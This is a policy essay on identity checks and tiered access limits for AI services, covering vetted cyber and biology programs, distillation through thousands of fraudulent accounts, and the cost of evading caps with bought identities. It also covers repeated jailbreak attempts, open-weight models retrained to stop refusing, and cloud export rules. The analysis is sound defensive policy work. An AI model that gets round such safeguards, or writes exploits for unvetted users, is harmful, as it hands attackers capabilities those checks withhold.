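No federal agency supervises how AI companies check their customers. Congress has paid more attention to the models than to these checks. A Senate bill, S. 5061, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding. In June, the Trump administration approved individual customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which went further than the tax authority ever did with e-gold. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", as O'Brien (2026)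 reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the administration's approach "de facto" licensing and wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. But the bill doesn't require customer checks, so an auditor might never test any. A useful audit would repeat the *Global Shell Games* experiment on AI companies by applying for accounts under false names and counting how many the companies approve.

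People who propose KYC for AI usually compare it with checks at banks, brokers or crypto exchanges rather than with e-gold. Didit predicts that opening an API account will come to feel like opening a brokerage account. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify anyone who wants enough computing power to train a frontier model, and describes this as a natural extension of KYC's success in finance. That success is doubtful, given how little criminal money the authorities recover. The comparison with banks also leaves out the problem of existing accounts. A bank normally checks a customer before opening an account, but AI companies, like e-gold, are adding checks to a huge number of accounts that are already open, so they have to decide what an unverified account may do.

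### A limit for each level and kind of work

A provider could set a limit L(v, c) for each combination of a customer's verification level v and the class of work c they want from the model, from harmless to dangerous. The limit should never fall as v rises, since customers shouldn't lose access by proving more about themselves, and it should never rise as the work gets more dangerous. It applies to each person across all their accounts.

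Three kinds of limit address different dangers. A volume limit caps the number of requests, which suits harm that builds up gradually, such as using a model's answers to copy it. A capability limit determines which requests the model will fulfil. An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps, and a limit on unattended action caps how long it may work before a person has to approve its next step.

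The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the limits fit together.

| Level v | What the customer has shown | Everyday work, requests a month | Work that could help or harm, requests a month | Highest-risk work | Agent's time between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Email address | 300 | None | None | 10 minutes |
| 1 | Phone number and payment card | 3,000 | None | None | 1 hour |
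| 2 | Government ID, selfie and stated purpose | 30,000 | 500 | None | 8 hours |
| 3 | Vetted institution with named users | By contract | By contract | Approved projects only | Set for each project |

Suppose a student signs up with an email address and uses the model for essays. When she starts building an app, she adds a phone number and a payment card, and can then make ten times as many requests. Later she wants the model to attack her own app to test its security. The same request could be used to break into someone else's app, so she first has to show her passport and explain what she is doing.

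Companies already use parts of this scheme. Nvidia's safety framework provides for KYC checks on users with "high output needs" and for caps on requests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the framework, gave it 0 per cent for proof that its containment measures are sufficient. A company can announce a cap without knowing whether it is low enough to work.

The provider also needs to recognise which class a request belongs to. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, says that simple limits on less trusted users already exist but that detecting dual-use requests as they arrive needs more research. If the detector is poor, it may block the student even after she has shown her passport.

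Some work should perhaps be off limits to everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access for the most capable systems. It also proposes a "Capability Boundary" above which nobody should build or deploy a system. In the notation above, L(v, c) would be zero at every verification level.

### Vetted users in cybersecurity and biology

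Cybersecurity is the best-developed case, because defenders and attackers want much the same help. A defender who has repaired a flaw may need an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to test the repair.

OpenAI began checking the identities of cyber defenders in February 2026, and in April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the company shouldn't decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves, and that strong KYC gives it an objective criterion.

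OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same requests at different levels of access. When a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, software for building websites, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With vetted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised users who pass stronger checks, ran the attack and broke into the test machine.

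OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and that it trained the model mainly to refuse less. The limit on capability is therefore a practical one, because the customer's verification level determines whether they can use skills the model already has.

Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its help article, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

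Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. An individual can get it with a paid account, a government ID, possibly a selfie, a description of their work and basic account security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that stage authorised attacks to test defences, and it allows each organisation up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

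Above the lowest tier, identity is a small part of the check. A passport shows who a tester is, but not whether a bank has hired her to break into its network. Anthropic therefore asks for evidence of competence and authority, such as security certifications, published vulnerabilities or redacted test reports.

Suppose two certified testers set up a firm in Lisbon. Anthropic has a route for small firms, but they can't use it until their business has been registered for a year. They may qualify sooner if the firm is credited with finding a vulnerability. They also need separate approval to work for clients, who may see only finished reports, not the model's raw output. These rules should keep out a criminal who registered a company last week, but they also delay honest newcomers.

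Anthropic also prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It doesn't verify some of the controls it asks about, such as background checks and secure devices, and relies on the organisation's own assurance instead.

Someone can still send requests as a verified customer by stealing the customer's API key, which is a password that software uses. Anthropic currently makes Defense Access customers replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, it won't allow long-lived keys.

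More access also means less privacy. Anthropic requires most participants to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI warns that it may restrict its more permissive models where it can't see who the user is or what they are doing, particularly on other companies' platforms.

In biology, OpenAI grants access through organisations. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, for qualified business customers in the United States, and in September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. Organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit and must restrict the model to approved users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A separate program gives vetted organisations fewer restrictions on OpenAI's main models. Its application form requires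 a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, so a marketing firm couldn't get approval to study viruses just by proving that it is a real company.

A biologist working alone can't apply to either program, whereas an independent security researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic. One possible reason is that nobody can recall a pathogen after its release the way people can repair software after an attack. Another is that a laboratory already has safety staff and rules that OpenAI can ask about.

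### The arithmetic of 24,000 accounts

Volume limits are most useful against distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding and using software tools.

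Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, as happened at e-gold.

Anthropic also identified the culprits from records rather than names, much as e-gold's investigators had. It compared internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still happening. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

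Sixteen million exchanges went through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, but they were unevenly spread. Moonshot sent over 3.4 million through "hundreds" of accounts, or about 3,400 per account even if there were 999. The other accounts averaged fewer than 600, so a cap strict enough to constrain Moonshot might have barely affected them.

As with splitting a payment, the cost of the identities needed is the total divided by the cap, multiplied by the price of one identity. The table shows this cost for 16 million exchanges, with a cap L on each identity for the whole campaign and a hypothetical price p per identity.

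| Cap per identity | Identities needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 | about 24,000 | $0.12 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| 100 | 160,000 | $0.8 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| 10 | 1.6 million | $8 million | $80 million | $320 million |

If the cap resets every month, a copier who is willing to wait needs fewer identities. Over six months, a monthly cap of 100 allows 600 exchanges per identity, nearly as many as the top row allows.

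Whether these sums would deter anyone depends on what the copy is worth. Didit puts the computing cost of training a frontier model at $100 million to $1 billion, and the cost of distilling one at roughly a thousandth of that. Didit has an interest in making distillation sound cheap. On its figures, $8 million for identities would be at least eight times the cost of distillation but less than a tenth of the cost of the cheapest training run, so a rich laboratory might still pay.

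A low cap affects honest users first. A programmer can easily send 100 requests in a day, so a provider would want to raise the cap for people who verify themselves. A copier can then choose among verification levels and will look for the one with the lowest price per permitted request, p(v)/L(v, c).

This example uses the monthly limits for everyday work in the four-level table above and assumes that a fake email account costs 5 cents, a phone number and card $2, and a stolen ID with a convincing face $200. Collecting 16 million answers in a month would then cost about $2,700 with email accounts, $10,700 at Level 1 and $107,000 at Level 2. Someone copying the model would therefore use email accounts and avoid the passport check. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep its best model off the email-only level or allow too few requests there for copying to be practical.

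Even $107,000 is very little for an AI laboratory. Identity checks are more useful when the provider is also good at spotting copiers. If Anthropic banned each Level 2 account after an average of 500 requests, the laboratory would need 32,000 stolen identities, which would cost $6.4 million, or $200 per ban. Without identity checks, each ban would cost it 5 cents.

Identity checks are relatively cheap for the provider. Didit advertises them at $0.33 each, so verifying 100 million people would cost $33 million, not counting the cost of handling mistakes and appeals.

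Vetted access will also attract impostors. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people had most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

### When one answer is enough

A cap on requests can limit distillation, which takes thousands of answers, but it can't stop an attacker who needs only one working exploit. In OpenAI's React example, a single request produced the exploit, so a cap of 100 requests a month, or even two, would have made no difference. Refusing the request at the lower verification level protects the website.

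Volume limits help a little where a model usually refuses forbidden requests but sometimes answers them. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability q of getting past the safeguards. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, q is 0.01, and somebody who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of success. A cap of ten attempts per account reduces that to about 10 per cent, but somebody with ten accounts can still make 100 attempts and has the same 63 per cent chance as before.

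Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it or publish it, so one success may be enough for everybody. But a hundred blocked attempts are easy to notice. Limiting blocked dangerous requests therefore makes more sense than limiting all requests, as does suspending a person after the third or fourth blocked one. This could catch a security student as well as a criminal, so suspended users would need a quick appeal.

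Request counts are even less informative for agents. Given a one-sentence request to test the live target, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a list of targets, looked for weak points, tried the exploits and saved the results. A volume limit would count this whole series of actions against another computer as one request.

A limit on unattended action could require a person's approval before the agent contacted a new outside system or after it had worked for a set time. Requiring approval limits the damage an honest user's agent can do by mistake, but it doesn't stop a malicious user, who will approve every step. For malicious users the provider needs a limit on capability, and Didit accordingly puts agents that can change things in the real world in its highest tier, with manual review.

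### People without the right documents

Document checks exclude people who can't produce the required documents. Anthropic rejects expired documents and temporary paper IDs, and users may need a phone with a camera. A refugee with an expired passport could fail the check, as could someone waiting for a new driving licence.

The usual reply is that people who are refused a higher level can still use the lower one. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses for its cyber program can still use its general models and any lower tier they qualify for, and they can reapply after seven days. They are treated far better than e-gold's unverified customers were, and the reply is a good one for somebody who wants help with a letter or a tax form.

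It is a weaker answer for someone whose work falls into a restricted class. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software but has no valid ID could have worse tools than an attacker with a good stolen passport. The general model will help the volunteer review code and patch known flaws, but it may refuse to test whether a suspected flaw is real.

The reply also depends on the lower level staying useful, but providers can change it whenever they like. When Anthropic's new ID checks became news in June, Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* described a common fear that companies under government pressure could make people prove their identity before using vital online tools. The reply would be more convincing if providers publicly committed to a minimum level of access without documents.

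An organization can also vouch for a person, as Sweden's migration agency does for asylum seekers who want a bank account. Employers already do something like this for AI. When a business on Anthropic's Team plan gets Defense Access, every user on the plan gets it, although the application asks for verification details only from the business and the person applying. This helps employees, but it doesn't help the volunteer unless a university or software foundation can vouch for him.

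### Proving that a user is one person

Many of these limits depend on recognising the same person twice, which doesn't require knowing their name. Cryptographers have designed credentials that separate the two. They could work like this for a woman who wants to use several AI services:

1. A government office or bank checks her documents once and confirms that it hasn't already given her a credential.
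2. Her phone creates a secret number, s. The office signs it in a disguised form, so it never sees s.
3. When she opens an account with a provider, her phone calculates a tag, t = f(s, provider). The function f is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
4. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that the tag comes from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret or her name.

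If she opens a second account with the same provider, her phone produces the same tag, so the provider can apply one limit to both accounts. If it bans her, the ban stays attached to the tag. Another provider gets a different tag, so the two companies can't use the tags to combine their records. The office can't recognise her tags either, because it never saw s. A provider could enforce per-person limits without keeping her passport details or a template of her face.

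Such a credential could also prove a single fact, for example that its holder is a US citizen or lawful resident. If enough users had already held such credentials, Anthropic could in principle have used them to comply with the June order without collecting anyone's immigration papers.

A digital document that software can check directly is a natural basis for a private credential, but Anthropic and OpenAI currently refuse digital driving licences. Their refusal is understandable, since a photo of a phone screen is poor evidence.

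Lost phones cause a more basic problem. If the office issues a new secret, a banned user can claim to have lost a phone and start again with a clean tag. If it keeps a way to reconstruct the old secret, it may be able to identify a user's accounts after all. A person with two nationalities might also get two credentials, though a limit of two identities per person is still much tighter than no limit.

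A nameless credential suits the lower levels best. It could replace the phone number and card at Level 1, and would suit people who don't want a company to connect their name with their questions. But it can't help investigators identify who committed a crime, and a provider that vets an institution needs to know which institution it is.

It also doesn't prove that the person using the credential is the one who obtained it. Somebody short of money could rent theirs out, and may be more willing to if it doesn't carry their name. If renting one costs $5, a distiller again faces the costs in the cheapest column of the table, even though there is a real person behind every account.

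## What pseudonymous accounts, resellers and self-hosted models would escape

When someone rents out a credential, the provider can at least ban a real person. Other ways around identity checks make enforcement harder. The developer of a self-hosted model cannot identify or ban its users, because their requests never reach the developer's computers.

### Accounts in somebody else's name

An account that requires only an email address escapes identity checks by design, and the provider compensates by keeping the account's limits low. A stolen identity is a bigger problem because it can unlock higher limits, and the verified name the provider holds is the victim's. The provider still sees every request, the payment details and the internet address. Anthropic used such records to group the thousands of fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns. A provider can close these accounts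 without knowing who runs them, but it can't tell the police whom to arrest, and it may not recognise the same person if they return with another stolen passport.

Other organisations hold some of the missing facts. The office that issued a passport knows whether the holder has reported it lost, and the card company knows who pays the bill. A contractor that checks documents for several AI companies could notice one face under two names, but only by comparing faces across all its clients' customers, which would make the privacy problem worse.

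A verified customer who acts for somebody else is harder to catch, because the identity is genuine. Suppose a consultant passes every check and then queries the model for a client the provider would have refused. The provider sees, at most, that her requests don't fit the work she described. Banks try to address this by asking who really owns or controls a business. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that companies renting out large amounts of computing power do the same. Their list of possible questions covers a customer's directors, anyone who owns at least a quarter of it, and any firms to which it sublets.

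Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal requirement for companies to report their owners would help. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider must investigate an American customer's owners itself or take the customer's word. It is unclear how many verified AI customers act for others, but the *Global Shell Games* experiment suggests that shell companies are easy to get.

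### Resellers

Many resellers are ordinary businesses. An AI gateway, for example, gives a programmer one account and passes each request to whichever company's model suits it. To the model's provider, the gateway is a single verified customer with heavy traffic. The provider can read the requests but may not be able to tell which ones came from the same person.

A provider could require the reseller to attach a fixed code to each user's requests. The provider could then cap or block one user without learning their name. This works only if the reseller is honest, because a dishonest one could give the same person many codes. The proxy services behind the distillation campaigns show that some resellers are dishonest.

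Resellers are in the best position to check users' identities, as e-gold's exchangers were, and they have similar reasons not to. According to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, most AI services for developers issue a key to anyone with an email address and a credit card. The paper also says that many foreign users give up when a service asks for an ID and a live selfie, unless the process is quick. VOVE ID sells quick identity checks, but it is plausible that a reseller that checks its users will lose some of them to one that doesn't. e-gold allegedly never asked its exchangers to identify anyone. An AI provider could require its resellers by contract to identify their users, and test whether they comply by applying to them under false names.

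### Providers in other countries

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, began selling access to its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, priced in US dollars. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried it that day, reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. A customer whom Anthropic turns away can therefore buy something nearly as good for less.

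Anthropic can't see what that customer does next, but Moonshot can, because the requests run on its computers. The Chinese government could also require checks. It already requires real names for generative AI at home, although it is unclear how far that rule applies to Moonshot's customers abroad. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Those rules would limit what Chinese companies may sell abroad, whoever the buyer is.

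American authorities shut down Liberty Reserve in Costa Rica, but they have much less power over a company in Beijing. Egan and Heim warned that strict checks in one country could push cloud computing customers who value privacy towards countries with looser rules, and they recommended an international body modelled on the FATF. The FATF took decades to develop, and many businesses still ignore its standards.

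### Running the model yourself

An open-weight model needs no account, so it has no verification levels. Nobody caps the number of requests or suspends a user after the third dangerous one. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing. AsiaOne notes that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than with a hosted service. The developer may know how many people downloaded the model from its own page, but not what they do with it.

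How much this weakens identity checks depends on how good these models are. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring at least as high and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

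The gap is wider on other measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how models handle new problems. Raschka also points out that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they did not release.

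By these figures, restricting a skill by verification level works only for a limited time. If Anthropic reserves a new hacking skill for verified defenders, an attacker without an ID may have to wait between two and ten months for an open-weight model with the same skill. Defenders can do a lot in that time, but the delay helps only if they use it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

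The best of these models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 18 of them, and more in practice because running it takes extra memory.

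Eighteen chips would cost $450,000 to buy at an illustrative $25,000 each, or $54 an hour to rent at $3 an hour each. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would fit on a single server with eight of these chips. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold a model less than a fiftieth the size of Kimi.

A company or a rich criminal gang can own the best open-weight models, while a hobbyist can own only a much weaker one. Most other people will rent chips or buy access from one of the many firms that host open-weight models. These firms have accounts and payment records and could check their customers. But they can all offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one firm's checks can go to another.

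### What Moonshot removed before release

A developer has its best chance to limit an open-weight model before releasing it. Moonshot found that Kimi's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning stage, where a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

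Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the removal.

Removing the security material thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had scored only 33 per cent. The new training would have added 57.5 points to that score, and the removal undid about a sixth of the gain. People who run the model themselves also aren't limited to three attempts, and they can try to train the missing skills back in.

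Moonshot's defence is that it doesn't want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. For identity checks, though, the right comparison is with what a closed model will do for a stranger with an email address, because closed models refuse ordinary users much of what they do for vetted ones, as in OpenAI's React example. By that measure, Moonshot has probably given unverified people a lot of help they couldn't get before.

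Its stronger argument is that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that nobody has looked at for years. Open weights also help the volunteer with no valid ID, whom Anthropic's cyber program would reject. He can rent a few chips for an afternoon and test whether a suspected flaw is real, without waiting for anyone to vouch for him.

### Criminals had to cash out of e-gold

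A thief with $5,000 in e-gold could pay other e-gold users, but few landlords or grocers accepted it. To spend the money elsewhere, he needed an exchanger, and the exchanger usually needed a bank account. This gave the authorities a limited number of businesses to license, watch and prosecute. They later policed bitcoin the same way, through the exchanges rather than self-hosted wallets.

A model's output can be used immediately, without an exchanger to convert it into something else. An exploit can run on the computer that received it, a fraudulent letter is ready to send, and a laboratory can train its own model on the answers it collects. The output also can't be taken back. The government could seize e-gold balances years after the crimes, but seizing one copy of an exploit doesn't stop the other copies from working.

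Some criminals face another check after they have used a model. Someone who uses an exploit to extort money from a hospital still has to spend the ransom, so an exchange may ask for a passport. Someone who gets a model's help in making a pathogen still needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the buyer. These checks are valuable because they work regardless of which model the criminal used or how they got it. But a spy who steals documents or a saboteur who shuts down a water system may not need to cash out or buy anything, and so may never face such a check.

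### Could cloud companies do the checking?

Anyone who wants to run a self-hosted model must first get computing power, so many people who write about AI policy want a second set of checks. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes between AI companies checking their users and cloud companies checking the developers who rent their chips. Checks by cloud companies have one clear advantage over checks on chip buyers. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut it off at any time.

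The table compares two proposals and one rule now in force. The last column shows whether each would check someone who rents 18 H100 chips to run Kimi.

| Measure | Whom it concerns | Threshold | The renter of 18 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Customers of cloud companies | Roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4 | Not checked |
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers of American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | None for the identity check | Checked if foreign and using an American cloud |
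| US rule of 19 November 2026 | Companies based in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, or with a parent there | About 760 H100 chips | Not checked |

Egan and Heim wanted to know who was building frontier models. They suggested a threshold based on the total number of calculations, set at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Cloud companies would issue warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and complete the checks before a customer crossed it. They would also report high-risk customers to the government. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold in 2023, so the burden would have fallen on customers who could easily bear it.

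Egan and Heim expected some customers to split their work to stay under the threshold, as people split cash deposits. Splitting is less attractive here, because training a large model works best on thousands of closely connected chips. To catch customers who split their work anyway, cloud companies would have to share information about them, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim proposed government guidance on sharing this information, along with encryption methods that let two companies compare customer lists without revealing them.

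American regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty.

Egan and Heim said that their proposal did not cover running models. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. At $54 an hour, somebody running Kimi would need more than a century to spend that much. Distillation would also usually cost too little to reach the threshold. The proposal would have identified the companies that train frontier models, most of which are already well known, but not the people who use the weights afterwards.

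### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a much broader rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run a customer identification program for foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, they would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could have barred particular people or countries.

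A cloud company would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, telephone number, email address and means of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Its program would also have had to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer. That is close to what e-gold introduced in October 2008. Because the identity check had no size threshold, it would have covered a foreigner who rented a few American chips to run an open-weight model.

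It would not have covered an American doing the same thing, or anyone using a cloud company with no American connection. The cloud company would have learned who the customer was, but little about the customer's work. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and some sell "confidential" computing, which makes looking technically impossible. They might notice from the number and arrangement of chips that a customer was training a model, but they might not be able to tell a hospital running Kimi on 18 chips from a blackmailer doing the same.

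ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the Commerce Department's plan would be ineffective, endanger customers' privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include proxy services and the systems that look up website addresses. Lawfare noted that allies might also resent the reach of American law and their dependence on a few American companies.

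Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and it was still not final in May 2026, according to VOVE ID. Its main requirements may not all survive, although the company treats their survival as certain because they come from two executive orders. President Trump revoked the second order, on AI, in January 2025. He issued the first, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, during his first term.

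VOVE ID also expects the rule to cover businesses that sell access to models. This is doubtful for a simple API, because the proposal defined a cloud service as one on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends questions to Claude can't do that.

### The rule of November 2026

The administration has since acted on a narrower problem. US export rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions.

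Under the rule, a business needs a licence to export or transfer chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing speed in US export rules. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

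Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule goes by where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts. It also counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

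The rule is a kind of KYC check, because a data centre has to know who owns its large customers to comply. It already seems to be having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. But the rule is aimed at Chinese AI companies, and it doesn't cover small renters or large ones from most other countries. About 42 copies of Kimi, on 18 chips each, would fit under the threshold.

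Its main effect on self-hosting could be indirect, through delays to Chinese open-weight models. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and their next models may arrive later if they have fewer chips for training. That would widen the gap Raschka measured and give restrictions on closed models longer to work. It would not delay American releases such as Ergo. The November rule also formally removed a January 2025 export category for model weights that had never applied to weights published by their developer.

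### Chips that nobody rents

All three measures depend on a business that rents out computing power and can see how much each customer uses. Someone who owns the chips has no such supplier, so there is no bill to inspect or account to suspend, and the model can run offline. Egan and Heim wrote that once a chip has left the country, the government can neither recall it nor control how its owner uses it. SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is around a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

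Egan and Heim considered extending their scheme to hardware sellers and to companies that use their own chips, and thought this would probably require a new executive order. A seller could check a buyer's identity and ask what the chips are for, but only once, and the buyer could later resell the chips or use them for something else. To catch somebody who wants to run Kimi, the check would have to apply to orders as small as 18 chips, so it would cover many universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. It would also come too late for anyone who already owns enough hardware and downloaded the weights in November.
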